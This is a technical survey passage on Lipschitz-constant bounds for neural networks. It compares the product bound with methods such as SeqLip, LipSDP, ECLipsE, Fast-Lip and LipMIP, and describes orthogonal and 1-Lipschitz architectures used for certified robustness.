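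Khromov and Singh studied much larger networks, trained in the usual way with no attempt to control their Lipschitz constants. They compared the product bound, including the sums for skip connections, with the largest Jacobian norm among the training examples. This norm cannot exceed the true Lipschitz constant, so dividing the bound by it gives an upper limit on how loose the bound is.

The largest gap was in ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet. The product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest Jacobian norm over 200,000 images. The bound was already about 10²⁷ before training. Sampling error cannot explain much of this gap, because in ResNet-18 the maximum over a random subset of 200,000 images was on average only about 11% below the maximum over the full training set of 1.2 million.

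Most of this disagreement comes from depth. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 neurons on MNIST1D, a small dataset with 40 numbers per example. Beyond two layers, the product bound grew roughly as depth to the power 3.3, and the largest Jacobian norm roughly as depth squared. By these fits, doubling the depth multiplies the bound by about 10 and the norm by about 4. In untrained networks, doubling the depth raised the bound by only about a quarter but cut the largest norm to about a sixth, so the ratio of the bound to the norm grew even faster with depth.

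Training affects the gap differently across networks. With one hidden layer of 256 neurons, the bound and the largest norm both grew by a factor of about 65 during training, so their ratio hardly changed. With 65,536 neurons, the bound grew 10-fold and the largest norm 40-fold, so the ratio fell to about a quarter of its initial value. In ResNet-50, the gap widened. According to the fitted trends, the bound grew about 19-fold between the 60th and 90th passes through the data, while the largest norm grew by about 22%.

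Width has a less regular effect. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, both the product bound and the largest norm rose with width until the network had about as many parameters as there were training images, and then fell. On CIFAR-10, the largest norm was 148 with 5 channels in the first layer, 756 with 10 and 106 with 40. But in the fully connected networks, the product bound seemed to rise again at the largest widths.

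Kuang and colleagues cite a similar range of excesses, from a factor of about 10² in a 2018 paper by Zhang and colleagues to more than 10²⁰ in the 2019 paper that introduced the semidefinite method. The transformer bound of 10²⁶⁴ in the previous section is probably even looser. Even so, Syed and Hu describe the product bound as arguably the most popular for large networks because it is so easy to compute.

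### What training can change

Many different sets of weights compute almost the same function. The usual training objective measures only how good the predictions are, so it does not favour the sets with a small product bound. Kuang and colleagues argue that the looseness therefore comes largely from how people train networks, and that adding the bound to the objective as a penalty can remove much of it.

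They prove this for a simplified case, a deep network with no activation functions whose square weight matrices must multiply to the identity. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 1. One solution has two layers, the first multiplying the two coordinates by 10 and 0.1 and the second by 0.1 and 10, which gives a product bound of 10 × 10 = 100. Using the identity for both layers gives a bound of 1. They prove that the bound is exact if and only if it is as small as possible, which happens exactly when each matrix stretches all directions equally.

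The product of the matrices' norms is at least the norm of their product, which is 1. Setting every matrix to the identity attains this minimum. Now suppose that the bound (the product of the norms) is 1, and let W be the last matrix. The earlier matrices multiply to W⁻¹, so ‖W⁻¹‖ is at most the product of their norms, and ‖W‖‖W⁻¹‖ is therefore at most 1. This product is the ratio of W's largest singular value to its smallest, so it is also at least 1. The ratio is therefore 1, and all of W's singular values are equal. The same argument applies to the remaining matrices.

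Networks with activation functions have less freedom to change their weights without changing the function, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but there is some evidence that the effect still occurs. Kuang and colleagues point to a side result in the 2021 paper by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, where a network's product bound became tight when the training objective penalized a large bound.

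In their own experiments, they trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST and penalised the product bound. Every 200 steps, they multiplied the penalty's weight by the ratio of the current bound to a target between 10 and 100, so the weight grew whenever the bound was above the target. Test accuracy stayed between 98.05% and 98.79% for every target. Keeping the bound small therefore lowered accuracy only slightly on this easy dataset, but they did not measure the true Lipschitz constants, so the experiment does not show how tight the bounds were.

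To lower the product bound, the penalty has to apply to the bound itself. When Khromov and Singh penalised the largest Jacobian norm among the training examples, the test loss improved but the product bound barely changed.

In the chain of absolute values, a penalty could lower the bound from 2^k to 2, but no further. After the first copy, the signal is never negative, so a single neuron with weight 1 can replace each later copy, and the chain still computes |t|.

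With one hidden layer, no choice of weights gives a bound below 2. Let the neurons have input weights w_i and output weights a_i. For large positive t, only the neurons with positive w_i respond, so their products a_i w_i must add up to 1. For large negative t, only the neurons with negative w_i respond, and their products must add up to −1. The absolute values of all the products therefore add up to at least 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the product bound, which is the length of the input weight vector times the length of the output weight vector.

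Anil and colleagues' theorem on ReLU networks with small weight norms shows that adding layers cannot bring the bound for |t| down to 1, the function's true Lipschitz constant. Reaching 1 requires a different activation function, such as the absolute value or MaxMin. A training penalty also doesn't help someone who has to certify an existing network without retraining it.

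## Tighter bounds for a trained network

Someone certifying a trained network can get a smaller bound without changing the network. The product bound uses only one number per layer. Tighter methods use the whole weight matrices, the limits on the activations' slopes, or the location of the input, but they take more computing time.

### Limits on what any method can do

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute it for every network in time polynomial in the network's size.

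Scaman and Virmaux's proof uses a network that adds up its hidden neurons, f(x) = Σ ReLU(w_i·x). Wherever a given set of neurons is on, the gradient of f is the sum of those neurons' weight vectors. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, every set of neurons is on for some input. Finding the ℓ2 constant therefore means finding the set of vectors with the longest sum. Whether adding a vector makes the sum longer depends on which others are in the set, so we can't choose the vectors one at a time. With 100 neurons there are about 10³⁰ sets. Scaman and Virmaux show that maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, a problem already known to be NP-hard, can be written in this form.

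Jordan and Dimakis proved that even approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. They relate the task to finding the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edges between them, which is one of the hardest problems to approximate. Let d be the length of the network's description, which grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs and neurons. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that a certain logic problem takes exponential time. Under this assumption, for any c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about d^(1−c) of the true constant, so the factor it can guarantee must grow almost in proportion to d.

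Both theorems rule out a fast method that is accurate for every network, but a fast method may still be accurate for many of the networks people train.

### SeqLip

The Jacobian of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The product bound replaces the Jacobian's norm with ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖. Scaman and Virmaux introduced SeqLip along with their hardness result. It computes the norm of W₂DW₁ for every D and keeps the largest.

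For the two-neuron classifier from earlier sections, the four choices of D give norms of 3.162, 3.162, 2 and 0. SeqLip returns the largest, 3.162, which is the exact constant, while the product bound is 4.606. For the absolute-value network, SeqLip returns 1 while the product bound is 2, because the two neurons' contributions cancel when both are on. SeqLip can still be too high for other networks with one hidden layer, since it includes activation patterns that no input produces.

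With more layers there are too many combinations, so SeqLip separates them. For three weight matrices, it writes the middle one as W₂ = UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, and gives half of Σ to each side:

‖W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁‖ ≤ ‖W₃D₂UΣ^(1/2)‖ · ‖Σ^(1/2)VᵀD₁W₁‖.

Each factor contains only one of the unknown matrices D₁ and D₂, so we can maximise the factors separately. In a network with nine hidden layers of 20 neurons, this means trying about nine million patterns instead of 10⁵⁴. As a result, however, SeqLip accounts for misalignment only between neighbouring layers.

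In Scaman and Virmaux's experiments, SeqLip lowered the bound for a network with ten weight matrices from 19,248 to 2,463, but the true constant was about 17. For AlexNet it lowered the bound from 36 million to 5.45 million.

Layers with more than about 20 neurons have too many patterns to try, so Scaman and Virmaux search for the best D by gradient ascent. For very large layers they also keep only the 200 largest singular values. The search came within 1% of the true maximum whenever they could check it, but it can stop below the maximum. Later papers therefore classify SeqLip as a heuristic, and its figure for AlexNet is not a proven bound.

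### LipSDP for one hidden layer

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* introduced LipSDP in 2019. This method gives a proven bound without trying any activation patterns. It relies on the slopes of the activation functions staying between 0 and 1.

Take a network f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b), and let δ be the difference between two inputs. The neurons' inputs then differ by Δ = W₁δ. Let s be the vector of differences between the neurons' outputs. By slope restriction, every neuron i satisfies

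s_i(Δ_i − s_i) ≥ 0.

The outputs of the network differ by W₂s. Suppose we can find a number ρ and non-negative weights t_i, one for each neuron, such that

‖W₂s‖² + 2 Σ t_i s_i(Δ_i − s_i) ≤ ρ‖δ‖²

for all vectors δ and s, including ones that the network never produces. For differences that do occur, the sum is never negative, so we can drop it and get ‖W₂s‖² ≤ ρ‖δ‖². This makes √ρ a Lipschitz bound.

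Everything in the condition is quadratic in δ and s, so we can write it with a matrix. Let T be the diagonal matrix of the weights t_i. The condition holds exactly when the symmetric matrix

| | δ | s |
|---|---|---|
| **δ** | −ρI | W₁ᵀT |
| **s** | TW₁ | W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T |

has no positive eigenvalue. The unknowns ρ and T enter this matrix linearly, so a semidefinite programming solver can find the smallest ρ that works.

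The absolute-value network sends t to (t, −t), applies ReLU and adds the results. With T = I and ρ = 1, the LipSDP matrix has rows (−1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1). This matrix equals −vvᵀ for v = (1, −1, 1), so zᵀ(−vvᵀ)z = −(v·z)² is never positive for any vector z. LipSDP therefore gives a bound of 1, which is the true constant.

Setting every weight to ‖W₂‖² gives the product bound. For the absolute-value network, this means T = 2I, ρ = 4 and a bound of 2. Syed and Hu point out that, at any depth, the product bound corresponds to one choice of weights. LipSDP minimises over all choices, so its bound is never larger than the product bound.

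For the two-neuron classifier, the best weights are 9/4 and 9, which give ρ = 81/8 and a bound of about 3.182, 0.6% above the true constant. The excess comes from adding the neurons' inequalities together, which loses some of the information in them.

The original paper also had a version with extra weights for pairs of neurons, which was meant to give a tighter bound. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) gave a counterexample in which this version's result is lower than the true constant. The extra terms wrongly assume that the difference between two neurons is slope-restricted too. Suppose the input of one ReLU rises from 0 to 1 and the input of another rises from −2 to 0. The first input rises by 1 less than the second, but the first output rises by 1 more, which a slope restriction would rule out. The versions with one weight per neuron or one weight per layer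 remain valid.

### Splitting the problem into layers

For a deep network, the LipSDP matrix has a block for each hidden layer, so its size grows with the total number of neurons. According to *ECLipsE*, the amount of computation for n hidden layers of m neurons grows like n⁴m⁴, so doubling the depth multiplies it by 16.

ECLipsE avoids this by handling one layer at a time. Suppose the network's input moves by a distance of at most 1. The product bound encloses all possible movements of a layer's output in a sphere. ECLipsE encloses them in an ellipsoid, which can be narrow in some directions and wide in others. Each layer's ellipsoid follows from the previous ellipsoid, the layer's weight matrix and the slope restriction. If M is the matrix of the previous ellipsoid, meaning that every possible movement z satisfies zᵀMz ≤ 1, then the new matrix is

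Λ − ¼ΛWM⁻¹WᵀΛ,

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative weights that plays the same role as T. The final bound is the greatest length that the last weight matrix can give to any vector in the last ellipsoid.

This split is exact for given weights, but ECLipsE has to choose each layer's weights before it reaches the later layers. It chooses them by solving a small semidefinite program that also involves the next weight matrix. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, leaves out the next matrix and computes a single weight for each layer from a formula.

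For the absolute-value network, the product bound puts the movement of the two hidden neurons inside a circle of radius √2. ECLipsE-Fast replaces the circle with an ellipse that extends 1 in the direction (1, 1) and √2 in the direction (1, −1). The final layer adds the two neurons, so only movement along (1, 1) matters, and the layer multiplies it by √2, giving a bound of 1.414. ECLipsE takes the final layer into account and narrows the ellipse along (1, 1) to almost 0.707, which makes it very long along (1, −1) but brings the bound close to 1.

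The table gives bounds and times from *ECLipsE* for random ReLU networks, computed on a laptop.

| Method | 20 layers of 80 neurons | Time | 100 layers of 100 neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 4.02 | negligible | 95.3 | negligible |
| LipSDP, one weight per neuron | 3.08 | 303 s | none | over 15 min |
| LipSDP, one weight per layer | 3.53 | 125 s | none | over 15 min |
| ECLipsE | 3.08 | 28 s | 57.7 | 189 s |
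| ECLipsE-Fast | 3.54 | 0.05 s | 74.6 | 0.19 s |

Choosing the weights layer by layer barely reduces the bound's accuracy here. Width is a harder problem than depth, because ECLipsE's running time grows like nm⁴ for n layers of m neurons. With 50 layers, ECLipsE took 23 minutes for 200 neurons per layer and did not finish within half an hour for 300. ECLipsE-Fast, whose running time grows like nm³, took 16 seconds for 1,000 neurons per layer, but its bound was only 9% below the product bound.

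Syed and Hu improve ECLipsE-Fast without a solver. They multiply its weights by a constant c between 0 and 2, where c = 1 is the original method. For the absolute-value network, raising c to 1.9 lowers the bound from 1.414 to 1.026. They also derive other formulas for the weights, including one that uses row sums instead of a spectral norm. Every formula gives a valid bound, so a user can compute them all and keep the smallest.

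This lowered the bound from 18.79 to 17.32 on an MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, and from 74.57 to 67.64 on a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons. The best choice varies between networks. Setting c to 1.3 helped on MNIST but made the bounds for the deep random networks worse.

Control engineers have a similar problem when a neural network steers a machine. The simplest stability test multiplies the network's Lipschitz bound by a corresponding number for the machine, and disturbances die out if the product is below 1. This takes little computation, but stable systems often fail the test. More precise tests put the machine and every neuron into one semidefinite program, which becomes too large for deep networks. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) uses a layer-by-layer decomposition to derive an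 intermediate test. The size of its matrix inequalities for the control analysis depends on the widths of the last two layers but not on the depth.

### How much of the gain comes from rescaling

Semidefinite solvers are slow, but a simpler method can achieve much of the same improvement. In the MNIST test by Kuang and colleagues from the previous section, rescaling the neurons achieved more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time.

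If LipSDP has a separate weight t_i for each neuron, it automatically gives the benefit of rescaling. Dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by λ and multiplying its outgoing weights by λ divides both Δ_i and s_i by λ. Multiplying t_i by λ² then restores the original inequality, so the bound doesn't change. With only one such weight per layer, LipSDP cannot make this correction for individual neurons, and a badly scaled network gets a worse bound.

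Kuang and colleagues also show that the idea works for activations such as tanh, where rescaling the weights would change the network's function. Their argument uses the Jacobian. For any diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries,

W₂DW₁ = (W₂Λ)D(Λ⁻¹W₁),

because diagonal matrices can be multiplied in any order. If no slope in D exceeds 1 in absolute value, ‖W₂Λ‖‖Λ⁻¹W₁‖ is a Lipschitz bound for the original network. An analyst can therefore choose Λ to minimise this product without changing any weights.

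### Biases and impossible activation patterns

The LipSDP matrix contains the weights but not the biases, so its bound holds for every choice of biases. The bound is therefore too high for a network whose biases give it a smaller Lipschitz constant than other biases would with the same weights. The bound also holds for every activation with slopes between 0 and 1.

The pairs of ReLU neurons in the previous section cancel everywhere under some biases but not under others. LipSDP gives the same bound in both cases, and that bound has to be valid for the pairs that don't cancel, so a better solver cannot lower it for the pairs that do.

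Global methods based on slope restriction also cannot rule out activation patterns that never occur. The earlier pair of neurons, with weights 1,000 and −1,000, has an output that never changes. LipSDP still cannot give a bound below one million for it, because slope restriction alone allows both neurons to have slope 1 at the same time. Kuang and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler that addresses some of these problems by adding an exponential-time search to the semidefinite program.

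### Using the location of the input

Restricting attention to a ball around one input brings the biases back into the calculation, because they help to determine which neurons can switch on or off within the ball. Fast-Lip, a 2018 method by Weng and colleagues for ReLU networks, works along these lines:

1. Find the range of each first-layer neuron's input. In a ball of radius ε, the input of a neuron with weight vector w stays within ‖w‖ε of its value at the centre. For an ℓ∞ ball, replace ‖w‖ by the sum of the absolute weights.
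2. Sort the neurons. If the whole range is above zero, the neuron stays on. If it is below zero, the neuron stays off. Otherwise the neuron is undecided.
3. Apply ReLU to the ends of each range to get the range of the neuron's output. Use these to find the ranges in the next layer, and repeat.
4. Write the Jacobian as a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices, with 1 for neurons that stay on, 0 for those that stay off and any number from 0 to 1 for undecided ones. Find the largest absolute value that each entry of the product could have.
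5. Compute the norm of the matrix of these largest values. No Jacobian in the ball has a larger norm, so this is a bound on the local Lipschitz constant.

For example, at the input (−2, −1), the hidden neurons of the two-neuron classifier receive −4 and 1, and the second class leads by 2. Within a ball of radius 1 around this input, the first neuron's input can rise by at most √5, to about −1.76, so it stays off. The second neuron's input ranges from −0.41 to 2.41, so it may be on or off. The gradient of the score difference is then d(−2, 2), where d is between 0 and 1, and its length is at most 2.83.

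| Constant for the score difference | Value | Certified radius at (−2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 6.51 | 0.307 |
| Exact global constant | 4.47 | 0.447 |
| Local bound, ball of radius 1 | 2.83 | 0.707 |

The local bound gives the true distance to the decision boundary. Even the exact global constant gives a smaller radius, because the classifier is steeper elsewhere.

In deeper networks the ranges quickly become too wide. If two neurons both output t, and t lies between −1 and 1, their difference is always zero. Calculating with only the ranges gives −2 to 2 for the difference, because it treats the neurons as independent. Linear bound propagation reduces this error by storing a lower and an upper bound for each neuron as linear functions of the network's input. In this example, the t terms then cancel, giving a difference of zero.

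For an undecided ReLU, the upper function is the straight line joining the ends of its graph over its input range. If a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 3, its output is at most 0.75(z + 1). This line is exact at both ends but 0.75 too high at z = 0, and such errors can still build up. RecurJac, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, recursively computes lower and upper limits for every entry of the Jacobian and also handles other activations. A 2022 method by Shi and colleagues computes local Lipschitz bounds by bound propagation and can tighten them by dividing the problem into cases.

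### Local semidefinite bounds

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) combines neuron ranges with the ellipsoids of ECLipsE. At each layer, the current ellipsoid gives a Lipschitz bound L_i for the map from the network's input to the input of neuron i. When the network's input stays in a ball of radius ε, the neuron's input stays within L_iε of its value at the ball's centre. The method then finds the activation's smallest and largest slopes in this range and uses them, instead of the global slope limits, to calculate the next ellipsoid.

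For example, if a tanh neuron's input stays between 1 and 2, its slope stays between 0.07 and 0.42, while the global limits are 0 and 1. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope intervals never increase the LipSDP bound. If every neuron in a layer has a fixed slope, the layer is linear, and the method multiplies its weight matrix by the next one. This removes any slack caused by misalignment between the two matrices.

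The paper's printed formula for tanh is wrong when the range includes zero, because it takes the largest slope from whichever end of the range is closer to zero. For a range from −1 to 2 it gives 0.42, although the slope at zero is 1. A program that follows this formula could compute a bound below the true constant. The general rule just before it, which takes the maximum slope over the whole range, is correct.

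The benefit depends heavily on the size of the ball. Xu and Sivaranjani tested a 30-layer leaky ReLU network with 128 neurons per layer. Its product bound was 3 × 10¹⁰, but the norm of its Jacobian at the centre of the ball was only 0.0015, and no valid bound could be lower than that. As they reduced the radius from 5 to 0.00032, the bound from their most accurate version fell sharply at 0.04, and the bound from a faster version at 0.008. In the smallest balls, both bounds were close to 0.0015.

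In a small enough ball around almost any input, no ReLU or leaky ReLU neuron changes state, so the network is linear there and its Lipschitz constant is easy to compute. This is consistent with the hardness results, because the hard cases are larger balls in which many neurons may change state. Kuang and colleagues note that bound propagation becomes uninformative when the region is large.

Xu and Sivaranjani also ran their methods on networks of 30 to 70 layers with 60 to 120 neurons each, allowing up to an hour for each calculation. One 40-layer network was so flat within a ball of radius 1 that the local bound was more than ten million times smaller than the bound from LipSDP, which they had to apply to ten-layer pieces of the network.

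The gain was much smaller on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained with a penalty on large Jacobians. Its product bound was 236, and the local bounds made the average certified radius about six times as large. As with the local guarantees of Hein and Andriushchenko, an analyst has to try several sizes of ball.

### Exact search

Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, computes the exact local constant of a ReLU network in the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. It gives each undecided neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the inequalities

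z ≤ ua and z ≥ l(1 − a)

force z to be non-negative when a = 1 and non-positive when a = 0. Similar inequalities make a signal y pass through the neuron unchanged when a = 1 and become zero when a = 0. With these building blocks, Jordan and Dimakis write both the network and the calculation of its gradient as linear constraints. A mixed-integer programming solver then finds the largest gradient norm in the region.

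In the worst case the solver must check every combination of the variables. Usually it can discard many combinations at once by showing that none of them could give a larger gradient than the largest found so far. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound. LipLP is a much faster method that lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, and its answer is also an upper bound.

Jordan and Dimakis measured the errors of other methods relative to the exact constants. They tested networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, using ℓ∞ balls of size 0.1, and networks for a synthetic task with ten inputs, using the whole unit cube.

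| Method | Digits, small ball | Time | Synthetic task, whole cube | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | exact | 69 s | exact | 39 s |
| LipLP | +39% | 0.2 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | +114% | 21 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| SeqLip (heuristic) | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% | 0.02 s |
| Product bound | +213% | negligible | +997% | negligible |

On the small balls, the local methods were more accurate than LipSDP, and one of them, Fast-Lip, was also about ten thousand times faster. On the whole cube, where more neurons are undecided, LipSDP was far more accurate. Part of LipSDP's error probably comes from converting its ℓ2 bounds to another norm.

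These networks had only 60 or 70 hidden neurons, and Jordan and Dimakis don't expect LipMIP to work for large image classifiers. They see it mainly as a way to check faster methods and to study how training affects the true constant. In one such experiment, penalising the squared size of the weights gave a larger Lipschitz constant than training with no penalty. Adversarial training gave the lowest constant of the methods they tried.

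### Bounding the outputs directly

To certify a prediction, we need only consider the lowest value that the score difference can take in the ball. We can bound it from below without a Lipschitz constant by continuing the range calculations above to the final layer. The prediction is certified if this bound is positive.

If both were computed exactly, the direct range would always give a bound at least as tight as the one from a local Lipschitz constant. A local Lipschitz constant L limits the change between every pair of points in the ball, while certification involves only changes from the centre, which are at most Lε. In practice both calculations use approximations, and either can give the tighter bound.

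The two-neuron classifier has examples of both. The table gives lower bounds on the predicted class's lead that hold for all perturbations of the stated ℓ2 size. A positive bound certifies the prediction. The last column uses the exact local Lipschitz constant, which is 4.47 for both balls.

| Input | Size | True minimum | Plain ranges | Linear bounds | Local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
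| (1, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.42 | −0.84 | −0.06 | 0.42 |
| (−2, 0) | 1.2 | 0.61 | −0.76 | 0.07 | −1.37 |

At (1, 0.5), only the Lipschitz constant certifies the prediction. The second hidden neuron can be active or inactive within the ball. Plain ranges combine its highest output with the first neuron's lowest output, although no single perturbation produces both. Linear bounds avoid most of this error but lose accuracy by replacing the ReLU's kink with a straight line. The Lipschitz calculation loses no accuracy because the classifier has its steepest slope at the centre of the ball.

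At (−2, 0), only the linear bounds succeed. The slope is 2.83 at the centre and rises to 4.47 only near the edge of the ball, where the first neuron can switch on. The Lipschitz calculation applies the steeper slope to the whole distance. A direct range therefore tends to be better when the steep part of a network takes up little of the ball, and a Lipschitz bound when the network is about equally steep throughout.

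The methods also differ in how much computation they need to certify many inputs. Ranges and local constants must be recalculated for every input. A global bound from LipSDP or ECLipsE takes longer to compute but is computed only once, after which each certificate requires a single run of the network.

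## Networks built so that the bound is tight

The methods in the previous section start from a trained network. A developer who can still choose the architecture can instead build a network whose product bound is close to exact. The usual design is a 1-Lipschitz network, in which each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product bound is at most 1 at any depth.

Setting the bound to 1 is a convention, because rescaling all the scores leaves the certified radii unchanged. The radii do depend on how much the layers shrink the movements they pass on. Suppose each of ten layers has spectral norm 1 but halves the length of most vectors. A typical movement then shrinks by a factor of 1,024 before it reaches the output. The margins shrink with it, but the bound stays at 1, so the certified radii become tiny.

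Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, and then

‖Wz‖² = zᵀWᵀWz = ‖z‖²

for every vector z. All its singular values equal 1, so it stretches no direction more than any other, and neighbouring layers cannot be misaligned. A matrix with fewer rows than columns must send some directions to zero. If WWᵀ = I, it still preserves the length of every vector perpendicular to those directions.

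Anil and colleagues prove that if a network has one output, weight matrices of norm at most 1, and a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, then replacing each weight matrix with a suitable one whose singular values all equal 1 leaves the function unchanged. Requiring orthogonality therefore excludes none of these functions. A perfect certificate for two classes also requires such a gradient. Brau and colleagues point out that the distance to the decision boundary has this property almost everywhere. If the score difference equals that distance, the certified radius is the exact size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

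### Keeping weight matrices orthogonal

Gradient descent adds a small correction to the weights at every step, which usually makes an orthogonal matrix no longer orthogonal. Developers can restore orthogonality through the training loss, the formula that produces the weights, or the optimiser.

Parseval networks, from 2017, add the penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss for each weight matrix W, using the Frobenius norm. Brau and colleagues show that, with a suitable step size, one gradient step on this penalty changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. With repeated steps, every singular value converges to 1, provided they all start above 0 and at most 1. During training, however, the classification loss can move the weights away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few steps on the penalty after each update. The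 matrices end up only nearly orthogonal, so a certificate has to use their measured norms, since fifty layers of norm 1.01 have a product bound of 1.64 rather than 1.

A formula gives a strict guarantee. Training changes an unconstrained matrix θ, and the layer uses a matrix W computed from it. One such formula is the Cayley transform. It starts from A = θ − θᵀ, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A, and sets

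W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

If θ is the first weight matrix of the two-neuron classifier, with rows (1, 2) and (−1, 1), then A has rows (0, 3) and (−3, 0), and W has rows (−0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). Each row of W has length 1 and the rows are perpendicular, so W is orthogonal. In two dimensions, the Cayley transform produces every rotation except the half turn. More generally, Luo and colleagues note that it cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with −1 as an eigenvalue, which also rules out reflections.

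The matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, is another such formula. For the same A, it gives a rotation by 3 radians. Computers have to cut the series off, and stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix that makes every vector 4.61 times as long. A layer that uses too few terms may therefore not be 1-Lipschitz.

Other formulas only keep the norm at or below 1. Spectral normalisation divides θ by its spectral norm. AOL (almost-orthogonal layer) takes the absolute value of each entry of θᵀθ, then divides each column of θ by the square root of the corresponding row sum. Here the rows of absolute values are (2, 1) and (1, 5), so AOL divides the columns by √3 and √6. AOL needs no iteration, and training tends to bring its matrices close to orthogonal.

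| Formula applied to θ | Singular values of W |
|---|---|
| None | 2.30 and 1.30 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 and 0.57 |
| AOL | 1 and 0.71 |
| Cayley transform or full exponential | 1 and 1 |

In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the formula I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where V has fewer columns than rows. It reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. For V = (1, −1), it swaps the two coordinates. The formula involves no series or repeated approximation, unlike SOC, an earlier layer that cuts off the exponential series, and LOT, whose iteration lost orthogonality in Lai and colleagues' tests even in 64-bit arithmetic. A single such layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, since its matrix is always symmetric, but they found that deep networks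 of these layers performed as well as the alternatives.

Making a convolution's kernel orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. Most methods therefore apply a formula to the small matrix for each frequency. The corresponding kernel is generally as large as the image, so the layer works in the frequency domain and needs a Fourier transform and its inverse on every run. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of orthogonal layers and reports that the library's tests uncovered critical errors in existing implementations.

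The remaining approach changes the optimiser so that the weights never leave the set of orthogonal matrices. The optimiser multiplies W by exp(Δ), where Δᵀ = −Δ, instead of adding a correction to W. This condition makes exp(Δ) orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so W stays in the set. In two dimensions, the update turns W by a small angle. For an angle of 0.1, multiplying by I + Δ instead would lengthen every vector by 0.5%, which compounds to a factor of about 145 over a thousand steps.

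Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, observe that large networks train with small steps, so a few terms of the exponential are enough. At an angle of 0.03, stopping after Δ²/2 changes lengths by one part in ten million. Their update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. They reset all singular values to exactly 1 after each pass through the training data to stop the remaining errors from building up.

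### A residual layer that cannot stretch distances

The triangle inequality makes skip connections look incompatible with a constant of 1. Consider the layer

f(x) = x − 2Wσ(Wᵀx + b)/‖W‖²,

where σ is ReLU. The skip connection has constant 1, and the branch has constant at most 2‖W‖‖W‖/‖W‖² = 2, so the sum rule allows 3. The layer's true constant is at most 1.

The proof uses slope restriction. Let δ be the difference between two inputs, let Δ = Wᵀδ, and let s be the difference between the two outputs of σ. For ReLU, each coordinate satisfies s_iΔ_i ≥ s_i², so s·Δ is at least ‖s‖². Squaring the distance between the layer's outputs gives

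‖δ − 2Ws/‖W‖²‖² = ‖δ‖² − 4(s·Δ)/‖W‖² + 4‖Ws‖²/‖W‖⁴.

The middle term subtracts at least 4‖s‖²/‖W‖², and the last term adds at most that much because ‖Ws‖ is at most ‖W‖‖s‖. The total is therefore at most ‖δ‖².

The layer needs the minus sign to keep its Lipschitz constant at 1. For a single input with W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x), which equals −|x| and has slope 1 or −1. With a plus sign, its slope for positive x would be 3. The triangle inequality gives a bound of 3 in both cases because it uses only the size of the branch's movement.

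This design dates from 2022 and is called the convex potential layer (CPL) because the layer is one step of gradient descent on a convex function. Underestimating ‖W‖ makes the step too long. If the true norm is 1 and power iteration gives 0.9, the one-input layer has slope −1.47 for positive x. A later version, SLL, replaces ‖W‖² with a separate number for each neuron. It computes these numbers from row sums, as AOL does, so it needs no power iteration.

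### What 1-Lipschitz networks can represent

A network of ReLU layers with weight norms of at most 1 cannot compute |t|, as an earlier section explained. It can compute |t|/2, but using that instead would halve the certified radius of a classifier that needed |t|. Anil and colleagues observed a related effect in training, where most neurons in norm-constrained ReLU networks stayed active. This kept gradients from shrinking but left the networks close to linear.

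Sorting makes it possible to compute |t| using only steps with Lipschitz constant 1. The first layer maps t to (t/√2, −t/√2), MaxMin sorts that pair into (|t|/√2, −|t|/√2), and the last layer takes the inner product with (1/√2, −1/√2), which gives |t|.

Anil and colleagues prove that, on any closed and bounded region, GroupSort networks with constrained norms can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output as closely as desired. The proof requires a family of functions with two properties. The pointwise maximum and minimum of any two functions in the family must also belong to it, which sorting provides. And for any two inputs and any two target values that differ by no more than the distance between the inputs, some function in the family must take those values at those inputs. Brau and colleagues caution that the result is for ℓ∞ distances and does not immediately extend to the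 ℓ2 distances that most certificates use.

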